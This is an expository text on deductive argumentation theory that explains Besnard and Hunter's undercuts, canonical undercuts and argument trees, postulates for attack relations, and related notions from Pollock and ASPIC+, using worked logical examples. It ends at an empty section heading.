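1. β ⊢ ¬⋀Φ, because the claim of a defeater is inconsistent with the target's support.
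2. Ψ ⊢ ¬⋀Φ, because Ψ ⊢ β.
3. Some of the formulas in Ψ may not be needed for this, so let Ψ′ be a minimal subset of Ψ that entails ¬⋀Φ.
4. Ψ′ is consistent, because it is a subset of Ψ.

So ⟨Ψ′, ¬⋀Φ⟩ is an argument, and by definition it is an undercut of ⟨Φ, α⟩. It is more conservative than ⟨Ψ, β⟩, since Ψ′ ⊆ Ψ and β ⊢ ¬⋀Φ. ∎

The proof turns the colleague's rebuttal, ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, q⟩, into the undercut ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q))⟩. The undercut omits the premise ¬p → q, the rule that newspapers must keep quiet about people who are not members. The colleague needs only the resignation and the rule that someone who has resigned is not a member to challenge the editor's argument, so the editor gains nothing by disputing the omitted rule.

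The result holds because all arguments are deductively valid. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, nobody can consistently accept them all and reject the conclusion. A diner who simply finds the dish good has the argument ⟨{d}, d⟩, which rebuts the argument that the dish is bad because of the garlic. He must therefore accept that either the dish contains no garlic or garlic does not always spoil a dish, though he may not know which. The corresponding undercut, ⟨{d}, ¬(a ∧ (a → ¬d))⟩, denies only the conjunction of the premises.

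Replacing a rebuttal with its undercut removes the support for the opposite conclusion. The resignation defeats the editor's case for printing the story, but it does not by itself show that the paper must keep quiet. To find out whether it must, one has to start again from the argument for q and look for counterarguments to it.

Besnard and Hunter conclude that a search for counterarguments can concentrate on undercuts. For every defeater, there is an undercut that is at least as conservative. If no defeater is strictly more conservative than a given one, this undercut must have the same support and an equivalent claim, so the given defeater is itself an undercut apart from the wording of its claim. Besnard and Hunter's trees use only canonical undercuts, which negate the conjunction of all the target's premises.

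### Self-defeat, symmetry and endless replies

No argument defeats itself. If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ is a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩, then Ψ ∪ Φ is inconsistent. If Ψ were a subset of Φ, then Φ alone would be inconsistent, but an argument's premises are consistent by definition. A defeater must therefore contain at least one premise that its target lacks.

Without the consistency condition, an argument can attack itself. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* also describes a weaker system, simple logic, which only applies "if … then" rules to facts and allows inconsistent supports. In this system, the premises a, c and a ∧ c → ¬a give an argument for ¬a that attacks itself.

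Rebuttal is symmetric, because if β is equivalent to ¬α, then α is equivalent to ¬β, but undercutting need not be. The argument that Jones has resigned and so is not a member undercuts the editor's argument, but the editor's claim, ¬q, is consistent with the support {r, r → ¬p}, so the editor's argument does not undercut it in return. This difference matters when one evaluates a whole graph of arguments, for which Amgoud and Besnard (2013), in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*, find symmetric attack relations generally unsuitable.

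The direction of an attack can depend on how much the claim includes. Suppose the editor uses the same premises but concludes p ∧ ¬q, that Jones is a member and the paper need not keep quiet. This claim does contradict {r, r → ¬p}, so the two arguments now defeat each other. In general, an argument whose claim is equivalent to the conjunction of its premises defeats all its defeaters. Two arguments with contradictory claims also defeat each other.

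Even when an argument does not defeat its defeater, its premises supply a reply. Let ⟨Ψ, β⟩ be a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩. As Φ and Ψ are inconsistent together, Φ ⊢ ¬⋀Ψ. A minimal subset of Φ that entails ¬⋀Ψ is then the support of an undercut of ⟨Ψ, β⟩. This undercut has a defeater in turn, namely ⟨Ψ, β⟩ or another argument from the same premises, and so on without end. Any argument with a defeater therefore starts an infinite chain in which each argument undercuts the one before. For the editor, the chain can begin like this:

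1. ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩: he is a member, so we need not keep quiet.
2. ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩: he has resigned, so he is not a member.
3. ⟨{p}, ¬(r ∧ (r → ¬p))⟩: he is a member, so it cannot be true both that he has resigned and that this would end his membership.
4. ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩: he has resigned, so he is not a member.

From here the third and fourth arguments alternate forever. Neither side has offered anything new since the second step, so a reply to an objection cannot be enough to restore the original argument. Besnard and Hunter's argument trees avoid the repetition by requiring each counterargument to use a premise that has not yet appeared on its branch.

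One might also hope that a reply made in defence of an argument never attacks that same argument. Besnard and Hunter state that this is so for undercuts: an undercut of an undercut of an argument is never a defeater of that argument. As a statement about all undercuts, this is too strong. Three arguments from the Jones knowledge base provide a counterexample:

- A = ⟨{p, r}, ¬(r → ¬p)⟩
- B = ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩
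- C = ⟨{p, r → ¬p}, ¬r⟩

B undercuts A by denying p. C undercuts B by denying r. Because r is also a premise of A, C undercuts A as well.

The statement does hold when each undercut denies all the premises of its target. Let Φ be the support of the original argument and Ψ the support of its undercut. The reply to the undercut then has the claim ¬⋀Ψ. If this claim entailed ¬⋀Φ, then Φ would entail ⋀Ψ. But Ψ entails ¬⋀Φ, so Φ would entail its own negation, which is impossible because Φ is consistent.

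### Counterarguments and the consistency of Δ

A consistent knowledge base Δ yields no counterarguments, because the supports of an argument and its defeater are both subsets of Δ, and the formulas in those supports cannot all be true together.

The converse is true if every formula in Δ is consistent on its own. In that case, an inconsistent Δ contains a minimal inconsistent subset with at least two members. For any member φ of this subset, the other members are the support of an argument for ¬φ, which rebuts ⟨{φ}, φ⟩. The argument ⟨{φ}, φ⟩ satisfies minimality because φ cannot be a tautology, since removing a tautology from an inconsistent set leaves it inconsistent. In the Jones example, choosing p gives ⟨{p}, p⟩ and the rebuttal ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩.

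The exception concerns formulas that contradict themselves. Let Δ = {β, α ∧ ¬α}, where β is consistent. Δ is inconsistent, but no argument can use α ∧ ¬α, because every support must be consistent. All the arguments from Δ rely on β or on no premises, and none has a counterargument. So finding no counterarguments proves that Δ is consistent only if one has also checked that each formula is consistent on its own.

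This may be welcome in practice, since a self-contradictory entry does no damage to the others, but any useful information in the entry is lost too. Suppose a witness reports in a single formula that Jones has resigned, that he was in London all day and that he was not in London that day. The report can't then be used as evidence that he resigned. Entering the three statements separately would keep the one about the resignation usable and turn the contradiction about London into a pair of arguments that rebut each other.

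### Other meanings of "undercut"

Besnard and Hunter warn that some authors use "undercut" in a different sense. The best known of these is Pollock's. In his theory, as Prakken explains, discovering that a red light is shining on an object that looks red is an undercutting defeater. The discovery defeats only the step from "it looks red" to "it is red", since a white object would also look red under a red light. The object still looks red, and the discovery gives no reason to think it has some other colour.

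In classical argumentation, a counterargument cannot attack the step from premises to conclusion, because that step is always deductively valid. Adding the premise "if the object looks red, it is red" and using the light as evidence against it does not capture Pollock's example well. Denying this material conditional means asserting that the object looks red and is not red, and we cannot infer that from the light.

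A better solution is to include the assumption that conditions are normal. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* gives the example of Sid, a commuter who takes the metro if it is a workday and conditions are normal. The information that he is working at home contradicts that assumption without implying anything about the metro. This leaves open whether such assumptions treat exceptions adequately.

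Many authors now use the terms "undermine", "rebut" and "undercut". Modgil and Prakken (2018) develop ASPIC+, a framework in which arguments can contain defeasible steps as well as deductive ones. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) defines the three terms in this style. An argument undermines another if its claim conflicts with one of the other's ordinary premises, the ones open to dispute. It rebuts another if its claim conflicts with the conclusion of one of the other's defeasible steps. The framework names each defeasible rule with a formula that can be read as "this rule applies here", and an argument undercuts another if its claim conflicts with the name of a rule that the other uses. One can therefore deny that a rule applies without taking a position on its conclusion.

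| What the objector disputes | Pollock | ASPIC+ | Besnard and Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | no separate term | undermining | direct undercut |
| Several premises jointly | no separate term | no separate term | undercut |
| The conclusion | rebutting defeater | rebutting | rebuttal |
| The step from premises to conclusion | undercutting defeater | undercutting | impossible |

*On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-Based Argumentation* (2013) follows the 1993 usage of Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues, in which an undercut is an argument against a single element of the support. Besnard and Hunter call this a direct undercut.

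"Rebuttal" also has a slightly different meaning in each theory. In Pollock's theory and in ASPIC+, one can accept all the premises of an argument and still reject its conclusion. For example, one can agree that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly, yet conclude that Tweety does not fly because it is a penguin. In classical argumentation, anyone who rebuts an argument must always deny that its premises are all true.

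The two senses of "undercut" can be seen as related. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) points out that a defeasible premise can be described as a defeasible rule with no conditions. Attacking a premise is then the simplest case of attacking the use of a rule. But Prakken (2023), in *When is argumentation deductive?*, concludes that deductive argumentation and Pollock's kind of defeasible argumentation are semantically different categories, and that one cannot explain the difference in purely syntactic terms, by specifying the logic used to build the arguments. The red light example seems to support him. Someone who learns about the light has no reason to give up the premise that the object looks red, which was the only premise of the original inference. A classical undercut would have to deny an added premise about normal conditions.

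### Postulates for attack relations

With so many definitions available, it would be useful to know what distinguishes them apart from their wording. Gorogiannis and Hunter (2011), in *Instantiating abstract argumentation with classical logic arguments*, approach this through postulates, which are general conditions that an attack relation may or may not satisfy. An attack relation determines, for any two arguments, whether one attacks the other. Corsi (2021), in *Argumentation theory and alternative semantics*, restates the postulates, beginning with these three:

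- D0: Replacing the attacker and the target with equivalent arguments makes no difference to whether there is an attack.
- D1: If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩, then β is inconsistent with Φ.
- D2: If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩, then so does every argument whose claim is equivalent to β.

D1 holds for all four kinds of counterargument, since it requires only that every attacker be a defeater. D2 would fail for undercuts if their claims had to be written exactly as negated conjunctions, which is a good reason for the later practice of allowing equivalent formulas.

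Undercuts and direct undercuts violate D0 under Besnard and Hunter's standard of equivalence, while defeaters and rebuttals satisfy it. For example, the two equivalent arguments that Ann and Bob were both at the party start from different premises, one from α and β and the other from α ∨ β and α ↔ β. A witness's argument that Ann was not there, ⟨{¬α}, ¬α⟩, directly undercuts the first. It is also a defeater of both arguments, but it does not undercut the second, because ¬α is not equivalent to the negation of either of that argument's premises or of their conjunction.

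D0, D1 and D2 do not guarantee that there are any attacks. A relation under which nothing ever attacks anything satisfies all of them. Gorogiannis and Hunter therefore need further postulates to single out a particular relation:

- D2′: If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩, then so does every argument whose claim entails β.
- D5: If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩, then ¬β ⊢ ⋀Φ.
- D6: If the claim β of some argument is inconsistent with Φ, then some argument whose claim follows from β attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩.

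D2′ means that an attacker remains an attacker when its claim is made stronger. D5 limits how strong the claim can be. Together with D1, it makes β equivalent to ¬⋀Φ, so the attacker's claim is only that the target's premises are not all true. D6 ensures that a conflict leads to an attack.

The relation "is a defeater of" is the only one that satisfies D1, D2′ and D6. By D1, every attacker is a defeater. For the other direction, suppose that ⟨Ψ, β⟩ is a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩. By D6, some argument with a claim γ that follows from β attacks ⟨Φ, α⟩. Since β entails γ, D2′ implies that ⟨Ψ, β⟩ attacks it too. ∎

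D1, D5 and D6 each have a variant for attacks on a single premise, marked ′, and one for attacks on the claim, marked ″. D1′, for example, requires β to entail the negation of some premise, and D1″ requires it to entail ¬α. Combining the variants identifies six relations:

| What the attacker contradicts | Any claim strong enough to contradict it | Only a claim equivalent to its negation |
|---|---|---|
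| The premises together | Defeater: D1, D2′, D6 | Canonical undercut: D1, D2, D5, D6 |
| A single premise | Direct defeater: D1′, D2′, D6′ | Direct undercut: D1′, D2, D5′, D6′ |
| The claim | Defeating rebuttal: D1″, D2′, D6″ | Rebuttal: D1″, D2, D5″, D6″ |

The result for direct undercuts relies on minimality. D1′ requires that β ⊢ ¬φ for some premise φ, and D5′ requires that ¬β ⊢ φ′ for some premise φ′, possibly a different one. Together they give φ ⊢ φ′. If φ and φ′ were different, φ′ would be superfluous in the support, so they must be the same premise and β must be equivalent to ¬φ.

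General undercuts do not fit into the table because they may deny any selection of the target's premises. Gorogiannis and Hunter characterise them with two other postulates. The first requires every attacker's claim to be equivalent to the negation of a conjunction of some of the target's premises, and the second requires every argument with such a claim to attack the target. Together, these postulates only restate the definition of an undercut, so this result is less informative than the other six.

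The choice between the two columns depends on whether one prefers D2′ or D5 and its variants. Intuition supports D2′. If "we must keep quiet" is an objection to the editor's conclusion, then "he is not a member and we must keep quiet" should be one too, but it is not a rebuttal. The narrower relations have the advantage of excluding counterarguments that claim more than they need to. The proof about rebuttals shows that excluding them loses little when the aim is to challenge an argument, since for each of these stronger counterarguments there is also an undercut for the same argument.

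There is also some disagreement about D1 and D2, under which an argument's claim determines what it attacks. *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* includes an attack relation that does not depend on an argument's claim, to show that such a relation can be reasonable. If only the premises count, two arguments with the same claim may attack different targets, contrary to D2.

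Corsi considers a principle like D2′ for the argument under attack. Under this principle, whatever attacks a claim should also attack some arguments for any stronger claim. For example, an objection to the claim that most people support their government should also be an objection to the claim that most people support it and think that the economy is improving. She is wary of applying the principle without restriction, because classical logic may not be the right standard of "stronger" for defeasible reasoning, and because deciding whether one formula entails another is intractable in general, even in classical propositional logic. A realistic model might apply the principle only where the entailment is immediate, as it is from a conjunction to one of its parts.

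## Canonical undercuts and the argument tree

A single conflict in a knowledge base can produce many undercuts. Besnard and Hunter (2009), in *Argumentation Based on Classical Logic*, use the knowledge base {a, b, c, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c}. One can read a, b and c as the statements that Ann, Bob and Carol are each in a certain car, and the fourth formula as the statement that the car cannot hold all three. The argument ⟨{a, b, c}, a ∧ b ∧ c⟩, that all three are in the car, then has these undercuts:

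| Premises | Claim | In words |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬a | Bob and Carol are in the car, so Ann is not. |
| a, c, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬b | Ann and Carol are in the car, so Bob is not. |
| a, b, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬c | Ann and Bob are in the car, so Carol is not. |
| a, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬b ∨ ¬c | Ann is in the car, so Bob and Carol are not both in it. |
| b, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬a ∨ ¬c | Bob is in the car, so Ann and Carol are not both in it. |
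| c, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬a ∨ ¬b | Carol is in the car, so Ann and Bob are not both in it. |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | The three are not all in the car. |

All seven undercuts depend on the fact that the four formulas cannot all be true. They differ only in which of the target's premises they reuse and which they deny. If all n premises of an argument are involved in a conflict, there are 2ⁿ − 1 undercuts of this kind, one for each non-empty selection of premises to deny. An argument with six premises would have 63, and each of these would have undercuts of its own. Besnard and Hunter consider such numbers unmanageable and keep only the undercut in the last row, which reuses none of the premises and denies the conjunction of them all.

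### Canonical undercuts

An undercut of ⟨Φ, α⟩ is canonical if its claim is ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ), where φ₁, …, φₙ are all the premises in Φ, written in a fixed order. The order comes from an arbitrary listing of Δ and does not rank the formulas. It serves only to select one claim from equivalent ones such as ¬(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) and ¬(φ₂ ∧ φ₁).

*Some Options for Instantiation of Bipolar Argument Graphs with Deductive Arguments* (2023) drops the order and accepts any claim equivalent to ¬⋀Φ. This definition is shorter, but it gives every support infinitely many canonical undercuts, so anyone listing them still has to choose how to write the claim.

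Besnard and Hunter illustrate the idea with an example about a party. In this example, p, q and r stand for "Paul goes", "Quincy goes" and "Rachel goes". There is a rule that if Rachel goes, neither Paul nor Quincy does.

- Initial argument: ⟨{p, q}, p ∧ q⟩. Paul and Quincy both go.
- One counterargument: ⟨{r, r → ¬p ∧ ¬q}, ¬p⟩. Rachel goes, so Paul does not.
- Another counterargument: ⟨{r, r → ¬p ∧ ¬q}, ¬q⟩. Rachel goes, so Quincy does not.
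- Canonical undercut: ⟨{r, r → ¬p ∧ ¬q}, ¬(p ∧ q)⟩. Rachel goes, so Paul and Quincy do not both go.

All three counterarguments have the same support. Since ¬p and ¬q each entail ¬(p ∧ q), the canonical undercut is more conservative than the other two and can replace both. The replacement loses some information, because Rachel's premises imply that neither man goes, but the canonical claim is only that they do not both go. This weaker claim is still enough to show that the initial argument has a false premise.

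The definition in the 2008 book starts from maximally conservative undercuts, those for which no other undercut of the same argument is strictly more conservative. These are exactly the undercuts that deny the whole support Φ. An undercut that denies only some of the premises in Φ has a claim that entails ¬⋀Φ but is not equivalent to it. If the two were equivalent, the denied premises would entail all the others, which would then be superfluous in Φ.

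Canonical undercuts can represent all other counterarguments because every defeater has a canonical undercut that is at least as conservative. This follows from the construction that turned rebuttals into undercuts, which uses a minimal subset of the defeater's premises that entails ¬⋀Φ. The resulting undercut denies the conjunction of all the target's premises, so it is canonical once that conjunction is written in the fixed order.

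An argument without canonical undercuts has no counterarguments of any kind. Canonical undercuts also simplify the search for counterarguments, because all the canonical undercuts of an argument with support Φ have the same claim, ¬⋀Φ. Besnard and colleagues point out that the supports of these undercuts are exactly the supports of the arguments for ¬⋀Φ, so a program that can find every argument for a given claim can also find every canonical undercut.

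An argument can still have several canonical undercuts. Because their supports are minimal, none contains another. For example, if Δ = {a, b, ¬a, ¬b}, the argument ⟨{a, b}, a ↔ b⟩ has two canonical undercuts, with supports {¬a} and {¬b}. Suppose a means that Ann came to a meeting and b that Bob did. The argument then claims that either both came or both stayed away. One objector reports that Ann was absent, and another that Bob was. Each report implies that the argument has a false premise, but the two reports together entail its claim.

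A canonical undercut never shares a premise with its target. Suppose φ were in both Φ and Ψ. Then Ψ without φ would still be inconsistent with Φ, because Φ contains φ. It would therefore still entail ¬⋀Φ, so Ψ would not be minimal. The first six undercuts in the table about the car are not canonical because they share premises with their target.

The same reasoning gives a method for finding an argument's canonical undercuts. Φ ∪ Ψ is inconsistent, so it contains a minimal inconsistent set. The part of this set outside Φ already entails ¬⋀Φ, so it must be the whole of Ψ. One can therefore take each minimal inconsistent subset of Δ that overlaps with the argument's support and remove the overlap. The supports of the canonical undercuts are the resulting sets that do not contain another resulting set.

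### Duplicates

Besnard and Hunter call two undercuts duplicates if swapping some of the premises one uses with the premises it denies produces the other. Formally, one undercut has support Γ ∪ Φ and claim ¬⋀Ψ, and the other has support Γ ∪ Ψ and claim ¬⋀Φ. Both depend on the inconsistency of Γ ∪ Φ ∪ Ψ.

In the earlier example about a flight, ⟨{c, ¬c ∨ ¬l}, ¬l⟩ and ⟨{l, ¬c ∨ ¬l}, ¬c⟩ are duplicates. One speaker assumes that the flight is low-cost and concludes that it is not luxurious, while the other assumes that it is luxurious and concludes that it is not low-cost. Here Γ is {¬c ∨ ¬l}, Φ is {c} and Ψ is {l}.

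The duplicate relation is not transitive, so it is narrower than the everyday idea of making the same point. In the car example, "Bob and Carol are in the car, so Ann is not" is a duplicate of "Ann and Carol are in the car, so Bob is not", which is a duplicate of "Bob is in the car, so Ann and Carol are not both in it". But the first and third arguments are not duplicates of each other, because no exchange of premises turns one into the other.

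Duplicates multiply quickly when people reply to objections. Take the argument ⟨{p}, p⟩, that Simon Jones is a Member of Parliament, and its canonical undercut ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩, that he has resigned and so is not. The undercut has three undercuts that are duplicates of it:

- ⟨{p, r → ¬p}, ¬r⟩: he is a member, so he has not resigned.
- ⟨{p, r}, ¬(r → ¬p)⟩: he is a member and has resigned, so resigning does not end membership.
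- ⟨{p}, ¬(r ∧ (r → ¬p))⟩: he is a member, so it cannot be true both that he has resigned and that this would end his membership.

Besnard and Hunter prove that a canonical undercut with m premises has at least 2ᵐ − 1 canonical undercuts of its own, one for each non-empty subset of its premises. The undercut for a given subset denies the premises in that subset, and its support consists of the remaining premises and those premises of the original argument that take part in the conflict.

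These replies fit the definition of a duplicate only if every premise of the original argument is involved in the conflict. The editor's argument ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩ does not meet this condition, because p → ¬q plays no role in the conflict over Jones's seat. The three replies still exist and are just as repetitive.

Only the last of the three replies is canonical. Two canonical undercuts of the same argument are never duplicates. They have the same claim, so if they were duplicates, Φ and Ψ would contain the same premises and the two undercuts would be the same argument.

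### The argument tree

Using only canonical undercuts limits how many objections an argument has, but it does not stop two sides from repeating themselves forever. An argument tree also prevents this. It is a tree of arguments that satisfies three conditions:

1. The root is an argument for the claim α.
2. No node has a support that is a subset of the union of its ancestors' supports.
3. The children of each node are all of its canonical undercuts that satisfy condition 2.

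The ancestors of a node are the nodes on the path between it and the root, including the root. A branch is a path from the root to a leaf, which is a node without children. The parent of a canonical undercut determines its claim, so Besnard and Hunter write the claim as ◇. For example, a child of the editor's argument has the form ⟨Ψ, ◇⟩, where ◇ stands for ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q)).

Condition 1 gives every argument its own tree. The Jones knowledge base contains two arguments for ¬p ∨ ¬q, so this claim has two trees. The first argument, from {p → ¬q}, has no counterargument, so its tree is a single node. The second, from {r, r → ¬p}, has the child ⟨{p}, ◇⟩. If the trees were merged, it would be unclear that the objection to the second argument does not affect the first.

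Condition 2 requires each node to use at least one formula that is new to its branch, which excludes replies that only rearrange what the two sides have already put forward. For example, the colleague argues against the editor by modus ponens: if Jones has resigned, he is not a member, and he has resigned, so he is not a member. The editor can answer by modus tollens: if Jones has resigned, he is not a member, but he is a member, so he has not resigned. The support for this reply, {p, r → ¬p}, contains no new formula, since p comes from the editor's first argument and r → ¬p from the colleague's objection. Both speakers are pointing out the same conflict between p, r and r → ¬p.

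A longer dispute in the book has the same fault. A dairyman says the egg came first, a farmer says the chicken did, and they repeat these claims endlessly. Let e stand for "the egg came first", c for "the chicken came first", h for "the chicken comes from the egg" and l for "the egg comes from the chicken". Both men accept ¬(e ↔ c), which means exactly one of the two came first.

- The dairyman argues that the chicken comes from the egg, so the chicken was not first, so the egg was: ⟨{h, h → ¬c, ¬(e ↔ c)}, e⟩.
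- The farmer argues that the egg comes from the chicken, so the egg was not first, so the chicken was: ⟨{l, l → ¬e, ¬(e ↔ c)}, c⟩.

In the dairyman's tree, the farmer's objection becomes ⟨{l, l → ¬e}, ◇⟩. Besnard and Hunter also list ¬(e ↔ c) among its premises, but the two rules of the canonical undercut make it superfluous, because l and l → ¬e already contradict the dairyman's premises. The only canonical undercut of this objection has the same premises as the dairyman's first argument. Condition 2 excludes it, so the tree ends after two nodes.

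Condition 2 concerns premises, so it excludes not only a repeated argument but also a new one whose premises have all appeared somewhere earlier on the branch. A reply can reuse old premises as long as it has at least one new one. The same argument can also occur on two different branches, because the condition compares a node only with its ancestors.

It follows that no branch contains duplicates, except that the root and its child may be duplicates. Suppose that a node and one of its descendants were duplicates. The descendant's support would then consist of premises of the node and premises that the node denies. The denied premises belong to the node's parent, so the descendant would add no new premises to the branch. This reasoning fails for the root, which has no parent. For instance, the root ⟨{p}, ¬(r ∧ (r → ¬p))⟩ and its child ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ¬p⟩ are duplicates.

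Condition 3 prevents repetition among the children of a single node. Without the word "canonical", the argument that a flight is good because it is low-cost and luxurious would have separate children for "it is low-cost, so it is not luxurious" and "it is luxurious, so it is not low-cost". The condition replaces both with ⟨{¬c ∨ ¬l}, ◇⟩. Because the condition requires "all" canonical undercuts, the tree includes every objection that can be built from Δ, except those that condition 2 excludes.

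### Why trees are finite

The chain of undercuts and replies that begins with any contested argument can go on forever, but every argument tree is finite.

If the root has no premises, there is nothing to undercut, and the tree is a single node. Otherwise, the root contains at least one formula from Δ, and each further node on a branch contains at least one formula that no earlier node on the branch contains. A branch therefore has at most |Δ| nodes, where |Δ| is the number of formulas in Δ. The children of a node all have the same claim and differ only in their supports, so there are no more of them than there are subsets of Δ, which is 2 to the power |Δ|. A tree with a limited number of levels and a limited number of children at each node is finite. ∎

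Any claim also has only finitely many trees, because each root needs a different subset of Δ as its support. *Practical First-order Argumentation* (Besnard and Hunter, 2005) extends both results to predicate logic, provided that Δ is finite.

The proof relies on the fixed order of premises in canonical claims. If claims could be worded in any equivalent way, a node with one child would have infinitely many, all with the same support.

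### The tree for Simon Jones

The only support for ¬q in the Jones knowledge base is {p, p → ¬q}, so ¬q has only one argument tree, with the editor's argument as its root.

**Children of the root.** A canonical undercut of the root must have the claim ¬(p ∧ (p → ¬q)). This formula is false under just two assignments, those in which p is true and q is false, with r either true or false. A support for the claim must rule out both assignments, so for each of them it needs a formula that is false under it:

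| p | q | r | Formulas in Δ that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | r → ¬p |
| true | false | false | r |

Every support must therefore contain both r → ¬p and r. These two formulas are consistent and entail the claim, so the root has exactly one canonical undercut, ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ◇⟩. Neither formula occurs in the root, so condition 2 holds.

Any child of the node ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ◇⟩ must be a canonical undercut of it, so its claim must be ¬(r ∧ (r → ¬p)). When r and q are true and p is false, this claim is false and p is the only false formula in Δ, so every support must contain p. Since p entails the claim by itself, the only canonical undercut is ⟨{p}, ◇⟩. But p is already a premise of the root, so condition 2 excludes this undercut and the node has no children.

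The complete tree has two nodes:

- ⟨{p, p → ¬q}, ¬q⟩: he is a member, so we need not keep quiet.
  - ⟨{r, r → ¬p}, ◇⟩: he has resigned, so your premises are not both true.

In this tree, the 2008 book gives the lower node the claim ¬p, which makes that node a direct undercut. *Argumentation Based on Classical Logic* writes out the canonical claim, as the definition requires.

The colleague's argument for q has a tree of the same shape:

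- ⟨{r, r → ¬p, ¬p → q}, q⟩: he has resigned, so he is not a member, so we must keep quiet.
  - ⟨{p}, ◇⟩: he is a member, so your premises are not all true.

The reply to ⟨{p}, ◇⟩ would be that Jones has resigned and so is not a member, but the root already contains both premises. No tree from the Jones knowledge base can have more than two levels, because Δ has only one minimal inconsistent subset, {p, r, r → ¬p}. An argument and its undercut together use all three formulas, so no further undercut can add a new one.

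Besnard and Hunter collect all the trees for a claim and all the trees for its negation in an argument structure. The structure for q has one tree on each side. If a tree on one side has a single node, the other side is empty, because any argument for the opposite claim would be a rebuttal, and the node would then have a canonical undercut as its child.

### Trees with more levels and branches

A tree needs several conflicts to grow deeper. In *Argumentation Based on Classical Logic*, Besnard and Hunter use a dispute about whether an oil shortage will cause inflation. Let o stand for an oil shortage, b for more production of biofuel, g for a shortage of food grain, i for more inflation and w for the availability of unused biowaste, such as the rest of the wheat plant after the grain has been removed. The tree is a single branch:

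- ⟨{o, o → b, b → ¬i}, ¬i⟩: oil is short, so producers make more biofuel, which prevents inflation.
  - ⟨{b → g, g → i}, ◇⟩: more biofuel makes food grain scarce, and scarce grain causes inflation.
    - ⟨{w, w → b ∧ ¬g}, ◇⟩: there is unused biowaste, which allows more biofuel without a grain shortage.

The printed version of the objection also has the premises o and o → b, which it shares with its target. They are needed to conclude that inflation will rise, but not to derive the canonical claim. A canonical undercut cannot share premises with its target, so the tree above omits them.

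The knowledge base has two minimal conflicts. One consists of all five premises of the first two arguments, and the other of b → g, w and w → b ∧ ¬g. The reply about biowaste can enter the tree because it belongs to the second conflict, which contains none of the root's premises.

Another example in the same chapter concerns mobile phones, and its tree branches at the second level:

- ⟨{¬q₂, ¬q₂ → q₁}, q₁⟩: phones have no health risk, so they are safe for children.
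  - ⟨{q₄, q₄ → q₃, q₃ → q₂}, ◇⟩: phones emit strong radiation, which heats the brain, which is a health risk.
    - ⟨{q₅, q₅ → ¬q₄}, ◇⟩: there are many phone masts, so phones do not emit strong radiation.
    - ⟨{q₆, q₆ → ¬q₃}, ◇⟩: people can use phones hands-free, so phones do not heat the brain.
    - ⟨{q₇, q₇ → ¬q₂}, ◇⟩: hot baths also heat the brain, so phones have no health risk.

The objection about radiation has a fourth canonical undercut, ⟨{¬q₂}, ◇⟩, whose only premise is that phones have no health risk. The tree omits it because ¬q₂ is already a premise of the root. The remark about hot baths reaches the same conclusion, but the tree includes it because it gives a new reason. However, its formalisation is questionable. The remark is naturally read as saying that heating the brain is harmless, which would contradict only q₃ → q₂, but the formula q₇ → ¬q₂ rules out every health risk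 from phones.

A flat denial of a conclusion can also become a node. In another of Besnard and Hunter's examples, a vice-president tells a secretary that she takes orders from him, because everyone except the president does, and she is a regular employee and not the president. She replies that she is the president's secretary, not a regular employee, and that in any case she does not take orders from him. Her second remark addresses only his conclusion. In the tree, it becomes a canonical undercut whose claim is that his premises are not both true, alongside her objection about her job.

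### Complete and partial trees

The definition above describes a complete tree. From chapter 4 of their book onwards, Besnard and Hunter also allow partial trees, in which the children of a node are only some of the canonical undercuts that satisfy condition 2. *Practical First-order Argumentation* allows the children to be any undercuts and uses the name "canonical argument tree" only for trees in which they are all canonical.

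Partial trees are useful because people rarely know every relevant argument, and because a complete tree may be too large to compute or read. But a partial tree can also mislead. If the tree about mobile phones omits the three replies, it ends with an unanswered objection, and if it omits the objection too, the claim that phones are safe appears uncontested. Besnard and Hunter therefore warn that a partial tree is generally not a reliable account of the counterarguments. They propose starting with a complete tree and deliberately removing parts of it.

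One of their methods is to give each undercut a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it conflicts with its target. If the target is a general statement about n things, a single counterexample might receive 1/n and a set of m counterexamples m/n. The reader then chooses a threshold and removes every undercut that does not exceed it, along with all its descendants. They apply this to a tree with six arguments:

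- A₁
  - A₂, with a degree of 0.8
    - A₄, with a degree of 0.4
  - A₃, with a degree of 0.01
    - A₅, with a degree of 0.1
    - A₆, with a degree of 0.75

A threshold of 0.3 leaves A₁, A₂ and A₄. A₆ disappears despite its high degree because it answers only the negligible objection A₃. A threshold of 0.5 also removes A₄, the only reply to A₂, and so leaves that objection unanswered. Pruning can therefore change the apparent outcome of a dispute as well as its size.

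Another method removes what Besnard and Hunter call overzealous undercuts, whose premises entail the claim of the argument they attack. In their example, Andrew concludes from several facts about a new BMW that it is a luxury car, but his premises also include the irrelevant remark that Hume is not hard to understand. Basil accepts the facts about the car and objects only to the remark about Hume. Removing his objection seems right, but this is less clear for the objection in the earlier dispute over garlic, where both speakers think a dish is bad but disagree about why. That objection is also overzealous, but it disputes the only reason the original argument gives.

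One can also shorten a tree by merging siblings. If someone claims that everybody came, the objections "Ann did not come", "Bob did not come" and "neither of them came" can be combined into the last one.

### What a tree leaves out

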